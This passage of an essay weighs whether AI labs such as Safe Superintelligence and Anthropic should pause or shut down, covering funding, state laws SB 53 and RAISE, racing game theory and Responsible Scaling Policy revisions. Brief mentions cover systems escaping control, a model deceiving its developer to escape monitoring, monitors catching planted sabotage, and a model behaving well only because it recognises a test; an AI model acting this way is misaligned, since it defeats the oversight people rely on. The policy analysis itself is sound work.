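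Labs have commercial reasons to keep such records secret, and sometimes safety reasons too, as with Anthropic's redactions to METR's report. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's pretraining data gave competitors a clearer picture of its position, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with his company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The two curves will make it easier to compare the labs' speeds, but they can't show what OpenAI would have done without Anthropic.

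### Was early acceleration harmless?

Some defenders accept that safety-minded people sped up AI but say the speedup did little harm while models were weak. GPT-3 was not capable of a takeover, and it gave researchers a real system to study. Faster early progress may also have reduced capability overhang, and so the risk of a sudden jump later. Christiano, who was at OpenAI in those years, guessed that this benefit outweighed all the extra direct work the safety community would have done if progress had been slower. Critics reply that training larger models also increased demand for chips, so manufacturers made more.

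If a capable model arrives a year early, researchers who need to experiment on it lose little. Legislators, treaty negotiators and alignment theorists lose a year of preparation, because their work depends much less on having the model. Even if GPT-3 itself was harmless, developing it sooner could therefore have used up time that would be valuable now.

The labs no longer make this defence for today's models. In September, three days after releasing a new model, OpenAI wrote that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement and cannot assume that safety work will keep up. On the same day, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Fist and Khan add that in biology, where defences such as protective equipment take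 a long time to build, faster AI progress leaves defenders less time to prepare.

Speeding up AI development by a few months also carries more risk than it used to. In 2020, bringing a model forward by three months mostly meant people got it three months sooner. Now developers use the model to help build its successor, so part of the gain carries over to the next one. If the whole field reached the doubled pace that METR estimated at Anthropic, three months would bring as much progress as six did before, and people working on safety would have half as long to deal with it.

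## Is Safe Superintelligence a different case?

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has never sold a product or published a paper, so outsiders can't judge it by its record as they can Anthropic or OpenAI. Unlike those labs, it plans to build superintelligence without selling anything first. This would let it avoid competing over products, but everyone else would have no weaker versions to learn from.

### Two years without a release

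Ilya Sutskever founded SSI in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple. At OpenAI, Sutskever had run the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future superintelligent systems. In 2023 he took part in the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive.

SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion. It raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion in April 2025, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). Meta then tried to buy SSI, but Sutskever refused. Gross left for Meta at the end of June 2025. Sutskever told staff and investors that he was now chief executive and that "we know what to do" (SSI, 2025).

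Some people took the departure of Gross, a founder, to Meta as a sign that SSI had made no breakthrough. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this in November 2025, Sutskever answered that the move had given Gross a lot of cash and that nobody else from SSI had joined Meta. But he said SSI was still investigating whether its ideas were correct, which is less confident than his message five months earlier.

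On 27 July 2026 Nvidia announced that it had invested in SSI and would give it access to Vera Rubin, its next generation of AI hardware. Nvidia did not give the sum but said SSI's compute would grow "by an order of magnitude" (NVIDIA, 2026). Verdict reported that Bloomberg put the deal at $5 billion. Until then, SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*.

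If Bloomberg's figure is right, the three rounds total $8 billion, though SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) puts the total at just over $7 billion. SSI has about 50 employees, so $8 billion would be roughly $160 million per employee. A Chinese report on the deal, 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！* (2026), found only 33 people on LinkedIn who listed SSI as their employer.

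That summer Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has a stake in SSI, said on a podcast that SSI would launch its first model in August. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has also invested in SSI, wrote that he had just got access to the most important model release of the year. He did not name the developer, but 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) concluded from his post and Baker's remark that SSI's model might really be coming. A day later Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) expected a launch by early the following week.

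No launch followed the rumour. FutureSearch found no model, product or paper from SSI by 25 November, and cut its estimate of the chance of any release or announcement in 2026 from 38% to 3%. The rumour is therefore poor evidence that SSI has a finished model, especially because it came largely from people whose funds would gain from excitement about the company.

### The straight shot

On its website, SSI calls itself a "straight-shot" lab because it aims directly at superintelligence. It plans to make its AI more capable as quickly as it can, provided that safety "always remains ahead", and says this will let it "scale in peace".

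Taken seriously, SSI's commitment to keep safety ahead of capabilities is a conditional pause. If safety fell behind, SSI would have to slow its work on capabilities until safety caught up. But the company has not said how it measures either one, how far ahead safety must be, or who would order the slowdown. Capability and safety have no common scale, so without definitions SSI could always find some sense in which its safety was ahead.

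Sutskever has a scientific reason for working on capability and alignment together. He thinks the main weakness of today's models is that they are much worse than people at applying what they learn to new situations. A teenager, for example, can learn to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each attempt. He suspects that the same weakness makes alignment hard, because a model's grasp of human values may also fail in unfamiliar situations. If he is right, one discovery could make AI both more capable and easier to align.

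Better generalisation could also make AI more dangerous, because a model that generalised well from the wrong goal would pursue that goal more competently. Sutskever told Patel that the effect of better generalisation on alignment was "still unanswerable", and that nobody yet knows how to build the system he has in mind. He expected it to take 5 to 20 years, so it would arrive between 2030 and 2045.

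Sutskever was also tentative about what goals a safe superintelligence should have. He favoured an AI that cares about all sentient life, partly because he expects the AI itself to be sentient. Patel objected that AIs would eventually make up most sentient beings, so such a system might give humans little weight. Sutskever conceded that it might not be the best criterion. He also wanted some cap on the power of the strongest systems but was not sure how to impose one. Though far from a plan, these remarks are among the fullest public accounts of what SSI means by "safe".

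### Sutskever's change of mind

Patel asked whether SSI still planned a straight shot. "Maybe," Sutskever said. He still saw merit in avoiding the "rat race" of the market, which forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he said he might change the plan if superintelligence took a long time, or so that the world could benefit from using powerful AI.

He had changed his mind on that last point over the previous year. "I now place more importance on AI being deployed incrementally and in advance," he said. He argued that even people who work on AI find it hard to imagine much stronger systems, and that reading an essay about one has far less effect than seeing one work. He predicted that as AI came to feel more powerful, rival companies would cooperate on safety and become "much more paranoid", and that governments and the public would want to act.

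The events of 2026 partly support his view. After the Hugging Face attack, the heads of rival labs backed outside evaluation and talked openly about slowing down. Their reaction also weakens one argument for SSI to release a product, because the world has already seen what powerful AI can do from other companies' models.

Patel gave a different reason for gradual release. Aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, found faults and fixed them, and he could not think of a technology that engineers had made safe mainly by thinking about it beforehand. Other labs' releases are a poor substitute because, if SSI's system learns in a new way, years of experience with ordinary language models may not reveal its faults.

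Sutskever replied that even a straight shot would involve gradual release. He compared the system to a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job, so deployment would be a period of trial and error. Gradual release helps people adjust to the system's effects, but it is much less useful for finding out whether the system is safe to release at all. If the system can already escape control, it may be too late to correct a mistake once the first step has been taken. A system that keeps learning on the job may also stop behaving like the one the lab tested.

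Sutskever said his new view might affect SSI's plans. The July 2026 announcement still described a "straight-shot" lab with one product, so there is no public sign that it has.

### The case for leaving SSI open

Safe Superintelligence sells nothing, so it has no customers to lose when it delays a model. It does not need to respond to every release by a rival, and as a private company it has no quarterly results to defend. Sutskever's refusal to sell the company to Meta is some evidence that he can resist financial pressure. Anthropic, by contrast, must now answer to public shareholders as well as customers.

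SSI has also given its competitors little to copy. When Patel pressed him on how machines might learn as people do, Sutskever declined to explain, saying that circumstances made it hard to discuss. Anthropic's founders helped start the current race partly by publishing the scaling laws, and SSI has published nothing comparable.

SSI's direct contribution to the race also looks small. In the interview, Patel cited estimates that OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, when SSI had raised $3 billion in total. Sutskever answered that the larger companies divide their research among many projects, and that early tests of a new idea need little hardware. He said that no experiment for the original transformer used more than 64 chips. This is a good argument that SSI could make a discovery, but little reassurance that the discovery would be harmless.

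Sutskever's long-standing concern about superintelligence counts in SSI's favour too, but only modestly, because he has spent his career making AI more capable. In its announcement, Nvidia credits him with contributions to AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that began the deep learning boom, as well as to the GPT models and the research behind OpenAI's first reasoning model.

### The case for closing it

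SSI is another company trying to build superintelligence as fast as it can, and the usual defences of a safety-focused lab apply poorly to it. It can't lead a race to the top, because it has no practices for rivals to adopt. It doesn't warn the public about what its models do. The remaining defence is the hope that its system would be safer than a rival's.

The displacement argument is also weaker for SSI. Sutskever says the company differs mainly in its technical approach. If that approach is as unusual as he thinks, rivals would not quickly build the same thing without SSI, so closing the company might delay progress significantly. Otherwise, SSI adds little that other labs lack. But Sutskever also expects several companies to reach such systems at about the same time, which would limit the delay, and SSI's staff could take their ideas elsewhere.

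Secrecy would also stop protecting the world once SSI succeeded. Sutskever told Patel that a release would show rivals "that something different is possible", though not how the system worked, and that they would then try to work it out. Some of SSI's knowledge may spread earlier through Nvidia, which sells its hardware to SSI's competitors. Under the July agreement, SSI and Nvidia are working together on Nvidia's present and future hardware, using what the announcement calls SSI's "unique insights into the future of AI".

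A lab that sells nothing can still have a dangerous accident during internal work. The Hugging Face attack came out of OpenAI's internal tests. SSI could have a similar accident, and outsiders do not know what monitoring it uses or how many of its staff work on safety.

Its investors presumably expect a return on their billions. Globes wrote that some were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product, though it cited only unnamed estimates. Some also have other commercial interests. Globes thought SSI would probably repay Nvidia's investment by buying its processors, and Alphabet, another investor, owns Google DeepMind. When Patel asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said the answer "will reveal itself". Investors can wait years for a profit, but the pressure is likely to be strongest once SSI has something valuable, when caution would also matter most.

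The most distinctive danger is a sudden jump in capability. Patel described how one might happen even without recursive self-improvement. Copies of a system that learns as well as a person could take different jobs throughout the economy and then pool what they learned, which people cannot do. Together, the copies would soon amount to a superintelligence, and rivals and governments might have had no earlier version to study. FutureSearch's median forecast is that SSI will reach the frontier around June 2030 without showing the public anything before then, and it puts the chance that SSI will release nothing by the end of 2028 at 40%. These are one forecaster's guesses about a very secretive company, but they describe what the straight-shot plan would look like if it worked.

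Whether SSI raises or lowers the total risk of catastrophe depends heavily on information it withholds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that SSI has a 5% chance of building the first superintelligence. If its system would be 10 percentage points less likely than a rival's to cause a catastrophe, SSI lowers the total risk by half a percentage point. If its system would be 10 points more likely to do so, because nobody outside had tested it, SSI raises the risk by the same amount. Any risk from accelerating the race would be added in both cases. Outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to the truth, so SSI has not earned an exemption from any halt that covers other frontier labs.

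### What state law would require

Two state laws regulate "frontier developers", but their heaviest duties would not apply to a lab that sells nothing, however much money it had raised. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both define a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The heaviest duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

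The table compares the enacted text of SB 53 with the January text of the amendment that rewrote the RAISE Act. The first is from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the second is from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| Duty | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Applies below $500 million in revenue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Yes | Yes | No |
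| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments when releasing a model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Send the state summaries of risks from in-house use | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disclose major owners to the state and pay fees | No | Yes | No |
| Give safety staff an anonymous internal channel for warnings | Yes | No | No |
| Publish basic facts about a released model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
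| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Yes |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Let safety staff report serious dangers without retaliation | Yes | No | Yes |

Even the lighter duties would apply to SSI only after it started a training run above the compute threshold. A cluster that performed 10<sup>19</sup> useful operations a second would take about 116 days to reach that threshold. Nobody outside SSI knows whether it has begun such a run. If Sutskever is right that better learning matters more than scale, SSI might build a dangerous system without crossing the threshold.

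New York's law may not apply to SSI, because it covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and SSI's offices are in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv.

SSI would not have to publish basic facts about a model it kept to itself. It would have to report incidents, but the definition of an incident is narrow. Most of the listed incidents involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophe that has already happened. The one most relevant to a secretive lab is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

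Enforcement is weaker still, because the sections of both laws that set civil penalties for broken safety duties name only large frontier developers. If SSI hid an incident, it would break the law but face no fine under those sections. SB 53's whistleblower protection is stronger, since an employee who faces retaliation can sue, recover legal fees and ask a court for an order against the company. But that protection covers only employees whose job includes dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents.

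SSI would lose its exemption if a company with large revenues controlled it, because both laws combine the revenue of companies under common control. At SSI's last known valuation, $5 billion would buy Nvidia a stake of roughly 15%, which would not normally give it control.

A revenue test makes sense for a start-up that can't afford lawyers, but little sense for a company with $8 billion and a tenfold increase in compute on the way. New York used to have a test based on compute, which a lab without sales could have met. An amendment to the RAISE Act replaced it with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

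From 2027, a California state department must advise legislators each year on updating the law's definitions so that "large" covers "well-resourced frontier developers". A definition based on money raised, or money spent on compute, would cover a lab like SSI.

### What SSI would have to publish

SSI could voluntarily publish a safety framework. SB 53 lists ten topics that a large developer's framework must cover, including danger thresholds, outside assessment, the security of model weights and risks from in-house use. SSI could write about all of them without having a product.

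To make its claim that safety "always remains ahead" testable, SSI would have to name the safeguards it requires at each level of capability and let outsiders confirm when it had each safeguard in place and when its models reached each level. Suppose it promised not to train a model able to do a month's research unaided until its monitors could catch 99% of planted sabotage attempts. If evaluators confirmed the monitors in March and the model reached that level in June, safety would have been three months ahead on that measure. If the model reached that level before the monitors met the 99% standard, SSI would have broken its promise.

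SSI could also publish evidence for Sutskever's theory that better generalisation makes alignment easier. It might train its own model and an ordinary one to follow the same rules in familiar situations, then have outsiders compare how well each follows them in unfamiliar ones. If SSI's model did much better, the result would support the theory without revealing how SSI trains its model. The outsiders would still have to check that the model was not behaving well only because it recognised the test.

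Outsiders would also need to know what SSI intends to release first, how long it would wait between steps, what rights its investors have, and who can stop a training run. RAISE requires large private developers to tell the state who owns 5% or more of them, and SSI could publish that information itself.

Openness could help competitors, so both state laws let developers redact trade secrets if they explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Test results are harder to disclose safely, since rivals might infer from a very high score that a new approach works. An independent evaluator could see the scores in confidence and publish only whether each safeguard was ready in time. SSI has given Nvidia what the July announcement called "rare access" to its research, but has not announced similar access for anyone whose job is to judge whether that research is safe.

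## What would happen if one lab shut down alone?

If one lab closed while its rivals carried on, most of its chips and customers would probably pass to those rivals within months, and the frontier would advance slightly more slowly. The effect could be much larger only if the closure changed what governments or other labs did. Dickens (2026), in *A frontier AI company should shut down*, thinks a closure might do that. Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one lab would mainly change who leads.

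### Where the chips, customers, staff and models would go

The lab's chips would probably be reused sooner than anything else it left behind. In May 2026 SpaceX, which had bought Elon Musk's xAI three months earlier, rented Anthropic all the computing capacity of its Colossus 1 data centre in Tennessee, even though xAI was still competing with Anthropic. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reported that the deal would give Anthropic more than 220,000 Nvidia chips within the month. IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) described SpaceX as starting to rent Colossus to other AI companies instead of reserving it for its own models.

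If Anthropic closed, the suppliers that rent it chips would look for new customers, most obviously rival labs. They would have a lot of income to replace, since Anthropic's prospectus disclosed a compute bill of $518 billion (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). In time, they might also build fewer data centres.

Customers can also leave Anthropic at any time, while the company must keep paying for its computing power (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). If Anthropic shut down, programmers who use Claude would mostly switch to OpenAI and Google, and their payments would help those companies rent the chips Anthropic had given up.

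Staff are harder to predict. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to the company's employees, and nearly all of them threatened to accept. The board had only removed its chief executive, though one reader of Dickens's essay called the episode a failed attempt to shut OpenAI down. Still, the threat shows that a research team can outlast its employer. Anthropic's staff might be less willing to move, since many of them joined because they fear AI. Those who joined rivals would probably be the least worried, while others might go to governments or nonprofits, or retire.

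The lab's safety researchers could move to other labs and might make those labs more careful. If they joined a nonprofit instead, they would depend on whatever access the remaining labs gave them. Their influence on the field might shrink even if they all kept working on safety.

The lab could delete its model weights so that nobody could use or steal them, but its researchers would still know how to build another model. Clymer (2025) notes in *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* that an attacker can get research insights from the people who remember them, whereas nobody can recite a model's weights.

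Creditors or the US government might also prevent the deletion. A company that closed owing hundreds of billions of dollars would probably go bankrupt, and its creditors would want to sell the weights. Another reader of Dickens's essay expected the government to demand the weights, chips and research on national security grounds, then give them to whoever had the best political connections. Someone else thought this was about as likely as not, and doubted that officials could assemble a team as good as those at the leading labs.

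### How much progress would slow

We can roughly estimate the delay by guessing how much of the lab's resources rivals would absorb. Say the lab had a quarter of the field's chips and researchers, and rivals took over 90% of those chips and 60% of those researchers. The field would lose 2.5% of its chips and 10% of its researchers. If research depends equally on both, output would fall to the square root of 0.975 × 0.90, or about 94% of its previous level. Two years of progress would then take about seven weeks longer.

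If the lab had been leading, closing it would also cause a one-time setback, because the frontier would fall back to the level of the next-best lab. Closing a lab with a two-month lead would set the field back by up to two more months.

If one lab shut down, its rivals might feel less need to hurry, or they might speed up to win its customers. A LessWrong commenter also pointed out that the lab most likely to give in to criticism is the one that already listens to it, so the remaining labs would be less responsive to criticism on average.

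A delay of a few months has some value, especially now that AI is speeding up its own development. But it is a small gain from closing a company of Anthropic's size, so the case for a shutdown relies mostly on the message it would send.

### Would anyone listen?

Dickens does not mind which frontier company closes, provided it says publicly that it fears building something that could kill everyone. He thinks officials would find it hard to ignore a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars shutting down for that reason. By his count, at least three AI companies have said they might prefer to slow down but expect others to keep going. If one of them stopped, the others would have some evidence that coordination was possible. He doubts that a closure would produce cooperation or good regulation by itself, but he thinks it is more likely to work than racing ahead with some safety research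 on the side.

His argument depends on closing being costly. A warning alone can also serve as advertising, but very few companies would close a profitable or promising business over a fear they did not have.

An official might think there is a 20% chance that a lab's leaders sincerely fear extinction. If leaders with that fear would close the lab in 5% of cases, and leaders without it would do so in 0.1%, then a closure should raise the official's estimate to about 93%. But if the lab is failing, leaders without that fear might also close it in 5% of cases, so the official would learn nothing from the closure and should stay at 20%.

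A closure would show that the lab's leaders were sincerely afraid, but officials would still want to know whether they had good reason to be. One of Dickens's readers suggested that a rival's chief executive could even use the news as an advertisement, by announcing that AI had become powerful enough to scare off a competitor and that his own company knew how to make it safe.

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic said that slowing AI development would probably be good if it could be done effectively. It expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wrote that a pause by one lab "accomplishes much less", because it would change the front-runner without creating "the wider deliberative process that is currently missing". It also feared that a slowdown could let the least cautious developers catch up. Quartz reported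 that Jack Clark, who co-wrote the post, told CNN that AI development was like a car with a gas pedal and no brake. Anthropic can slow its own development, however, and lacks only a way to slow other developers.

Anthropic had submitted a confidential prospectus for its share sale that week, so it had a strong financial reason to reject a unilateral pause. Its claim about the front-runner is still hard to dispute, because chips and customers can easily move to other labs. Its claim that a pause would not start a wider discussion is much more doubtful, and Anthropic offered no evidence for it.

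A reply on LessWrong, *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, gives a counterexample. Claudia Plattner, the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity office, called for a German AI safety institute after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale. The reply proposes that Anthropic stop capability work for three months, put all its effort into safety, let outsiders verify this, and ask other labs to join. It argues that OpenAI and Google DeepMind would come under enormous pressure to follow, because their leaders had talked of stopping if others did. It also argues that Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs could not catch up significantly in that time.

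Commenters answered that Mythos had alarmed officials because the danger was specific and others could confirm it. Financial institutions with large security budgets had told the US Treasury that the model mattered. If Anthropic paused over a vaguer fear and resumed three months later with few results, officials might conclude that there had been nothing to worry about. Another commenter thought a pause would make a global halt less likely, because Anthropic would lose the market share that gives it influence with governments. A lab can probably use a pause as a warning only once, so there is also a case for waiting until more researchers elsewhere share the fear.

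Events in September give the sceptics some support. Executives at several leading labs called for restraint, and the White House responded with only a voluntary accord. But those companies were all still building, so officials could discount their warnings as involving no sacrifice. Nobody has tested how officials would respond to a warning from a lab that gave up something substantial. Dickens's readers looked for a company that had closed for a comparable reason and found none. The nearest example was the clothing company Patagonia, which stayed open after its owners gave all its non-voting stock, 98% of the company, to a climate nonprofit in 2022.

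### A fictional pause and its critics

A short story on LessWrong, presented as a news report around April Fools' Day 2026, describes a fictional case in which Anthropic stops training new models but keeps selling Claude. The company says only that its safety techniques are "not yet adequate". In the story, AI-related companies lose more than $800 billion in market value within two days. A bill to stop data centre construction gains eight sponsors in Congress, five governments call for emergency negotiations, and China expresses "deep concern". Sam Altman invites Anthropic's staff to join OpenAI, and several start interviewing at other labs.

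Critics found the announcement less believable than the job interviews. They thought the real Anthropic would pause only if something specific had frightened it, and would then have to show people what that was. One critic cited OpenAI's board, which gave a vague reason for dismissing Altman in 2023 and failed to persuade the people whose support it needed.

Another critic described a more plausible version, in which Anthropic discovers that its newest model is dangerous and cannot fix it after weeks of trying. METR and the British government's AI Security Institute review the evidence. Anthropic then presents it to the other labs, some of which have seen similar problems, and its chief executive asks Congress to make every company pause.

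The story's author accepted that governments would not react so quickly. Even if a pause led to serious efforts to write adequate laws, the author put the chance of getting them below 50%. The author meant the story to show that a pause would have large effects, not that it would succeed.

In the critic's version, people would be persuaded mostly by the evidence. A lab could publish the same evidence and stay open, and shutting down would mainly help convince people that it was sincere. Shutting down looks like a poor plan without evidence, but it might add a good deal to a case that was already strong.

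### Leaving the race without closing

A lab could also stop building frontier models and spend its whole budget on safety, as Dickens suggests. Carlsmith calls it "dropping out of the race" when a lab stops and accepts falling behind, and he agrees that this would free more resources for safety. He distinguishes it from "burning a lead", in which a lab that is ahead slows down only as much as it can while staying ahead.

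Clymer lists a version of shutting down alone, which he calls "self-destruction", among the possible endings for a responsible lab. He tentatively advises a leading lab to stay in the race, partly because it can drop out later. He says a lab about to fall far behind should move its chips and staff to safety work while it still has some influence. He thinks stopping would make that lab's warnings more credible, since officials might otherwise suspect it of trying to slow the leader down and catch up. But a lab that is falling behind has less to lose by stopping, so its exit would be a weaker signal than a leader's.

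The lab's main difficulty would be money. It could keep selling its existing models, but according to a guess in the LessWrong story, they would stay competitive for 6 to 12 months at most. Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025, according to Almazora, and its compute bills would continue after its customers left.

While Anthropic was paying those bills, rivals at least could not use the chips. If the lab in the earlier estimate kept all its chips for safety work and only 40% of its researchers joined rivals, capability research would lose 25% of the field's chips and 15% of its researchers. Two years of progress would then take about six months longer, rather than seven weeks longer. That assumes the lab could pay for the whole period and that suppliers did not make extra chips for its rivals.

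While the money lasted, this would be better than closing in almost every respect. It would keep the safety teams together, hold back more compute and still show that the company was willing to give up its lead. The research would reduce the danger only if the labs still building frontier models used it, but the same is true of any outside safety research.

### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

Many people see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, so they expect rivals to keep going. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues, for example, that every state and business would have a strong incentive to break a moratorium.

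Carlsmith's example of a race between two countries, which also applies to labs, suggests otherwise. In it, the risk of extinction is 50% if you build superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does and 10% if neither of you rushes. He doesn't rate how good each surviving world would be, so the values here are invented: 1 for a world you lead, 0.5 for one your rival leads, 0.8 for one you share and 0 for extinction. Each figure in the table is the chance of survival multiplied by the value of surviving.

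| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
| **You rush** | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | Equal chances of 0.5 and 0.2 = 0.35 |

Your better choice is to do what your rival does. If they hold back, holding back is worth 0.72 to you and rushing 0.5, while if they rush, rushing is worth 0.35 and holding back 0.2. A rival with the same fears and values would reason the same way, so both restraint and racing are stable once both sides expect them. This makes the game a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, rushing would be better even against a rival who held back. With these values, that would be true only if you put the risk from your own system below 28%, because winning alone would then be worth more than 0.72.

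Holding back is the better choice if you think your rival is at least 41% likely to hold back too. This condition is harder to meet with more rivals. If each of five rivals were independently 80% likely to hold back, the chance that all five would do so would be only 33%.

These figures assume that both sides choose without knowing what the other will do. A lab that publicly stopped would move first, and its rival would then get 0.72 for holding back or 0.5 for rushing, so it should hold back. In a pure stag hunt between two labs, Dickens's plan could therefore work even if no government reacted.

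Carlsmith adds that racing can be a mistake even against a rival who rushes. The table assumes only the first superintelligence matters. But if both sides build one, and each system could independently cause extinction, the chance of surviving both is 50% × 40%, or 20%. If each side is equally likely to lead afterwards, racing is worth only 0.15, less than the 0.2 from staying out.

### A rival who is not afraid

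The result changes if the rival thinks superintelligence carries only a 1% risk no matter who builds it or how fast. If you hold back, the rival gets 0.99 by rushing and 0.79 by holding back. If you rush, the rival gets 0.74 by rushing and 0.50 by holding back. So the rival will rush whatever you do. By your own estimate of the risk, your best reply is to rush too, which gives you 0.35 instead of 0.2.

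In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky said the AI race is full of players whose decision to leave would have very little connection with his own. He compared the situation to meeting tigers in the wilderness, where fighting back is not defection in a prisoner's dilemma. He said he would be very surprised if Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta or the people working on AI in China secretly wanted to slow down. Musk has since supported outside evaluation of AI labs, but that is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down.

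An unafraid rival might still accept a deal. With the values above, it would prefer shared restraint at 0.79 to an even race at 0.74, and would insist on racing only if it thought its chance of winning was above 60%. Carlsmith is less hopeful and warns that some players would not want an agreement even if everyone else slowed down. A lab that has already closed can't offer to stop in return for its rival stopping, so shutting down alone gives up something it might have used in negotiations with an unafraid rival.

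How harmful the exit would be depends on what the lab values. With the figures above, leaving would beat racing only if the shock of the exit cut the rival's risk from 60% to below 30%, which is a lot to expect from one closure. But a lab that cared only about human survival, and not about who led afterwards, would compare a 45% chance of survival if it raced with a 40% chance if it left. It should leave if doing so would lower the rival's risk by more than 5 percentage points, which a strong government response might achieve. Much of the case for staying in the race therefore comes from wanting to lead afterwards.

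The labs are probably a mix of both types. Pachocki, quoted by Axios, said all-out racing seems absurd, as a stag hunter would. Other developers may be closer to Karnofsky's tigers. If the unafraid labs are several months behind, the cautious leaders could stop for about that long without falling behind them. A lab could pause for three months, longer than OpenAI's brief pauses this year, and invite any other lab to join. This would help show which leaders were willing to cooperate. The lab would lose much less than by closing, and it could resume if nobody followed.

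### Whose exit would matter most?

In 2025, a reader of Clymer's essay guessed that if OpenAI, then in the lead, shut itself down and said its AI had done something extremely dangerous, there was a 15% chance the most important players would listen. The reader expected them to ignore the same announcement from Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek. Anthropic has since become much more prominent. A more recent commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought only OpenAI's or Anthropic's closure would get through to ordinary people and policymakers. The commenter thought most people would see any other lab's closure as an elaborate excuse for losing money.

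| Lab | Would the public and governments notice? | Safety work at stake |
|---|---|---|
| SSI | Briefly, and many would assume its research had failed | Unknown, since it has published none |
| Anthropic | Yes, especially people who follow AI policy | Probably the most of the three |
| OpenAI | Yes, and probably the most widely, because of ChatGPT | A lot, but probably less than at Anthropic |

SSI's exit would send a weaker message than any other lab's, because it has no product and no public results. Outsiders could not tell whether the closure had delayed progress.

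Anthropic's exit would be more convincing, since its staff have warned about extinction for years and would be giving up a fortune. But it would also remove the lab that scored highest in the Future of Life Institute's safety index and has given outside evaluators the deepest access. One of Dickens's readers also worried that people might misread a closure as surrender after Anthropic's disputes with the White House.

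OpenAI's exit would probably do the most good of the three. It would attract at least as much attention as Anthropic's, and Anthropic, which has the better safety record, would still be running. But campaigners have a better chance of persuading Anthropic, because more of its staff already share their fears. Getting Anthropic to stop training frontier models but keep its safety researchers would do much less damage than getting it to close.

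## Can a lab be relied on to stop itself?

Many defenders of safety-focused labs say these companies should keep building for now and stop once the danger is clear. Anthropic promised roughly this in writing in 2023, and withdrew the unconditional version in February 2026. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since chosen to pause some of their work, so far for weeks rather than months.

### The promise of 2023

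In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely modelled on the US government's rules for handling dangerous germs. Each level had its own requirements for security and release. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models outgrew its ability to meet those requirements. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming British support for such policies, called this commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

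The policy also required Anthropic to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more hardware. Anthropic aimed for the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the model would become dangerous. A model just short of triggering one test would therefore reach at most about two-thirds of the dangerous level by the next. If a model triggered a test before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to stop training until they were, or until it had shown that the test was too cautious.

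Two other clauses made the promise stricter. Anthropic said it would "manage our plans and finances to support a pause", and that dangerous models at other companies would not justify dangerous models of its own. It allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards imminent catastrophe.

Even then, Anthropic designed the tests, ran them and judged the results. Its board could also change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission.

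### How the promise changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has gone through eight revisions.

| Version | Change that most affects stopping |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Less frequent tests and no fixed safety margin |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Less protection required against theft by insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Firm commitments to delay now depend on competitors |
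| 3.1, April 2026 | Anthropic may consider pausing in other cases too |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4, July 2026 | New threshold for AI-run research |

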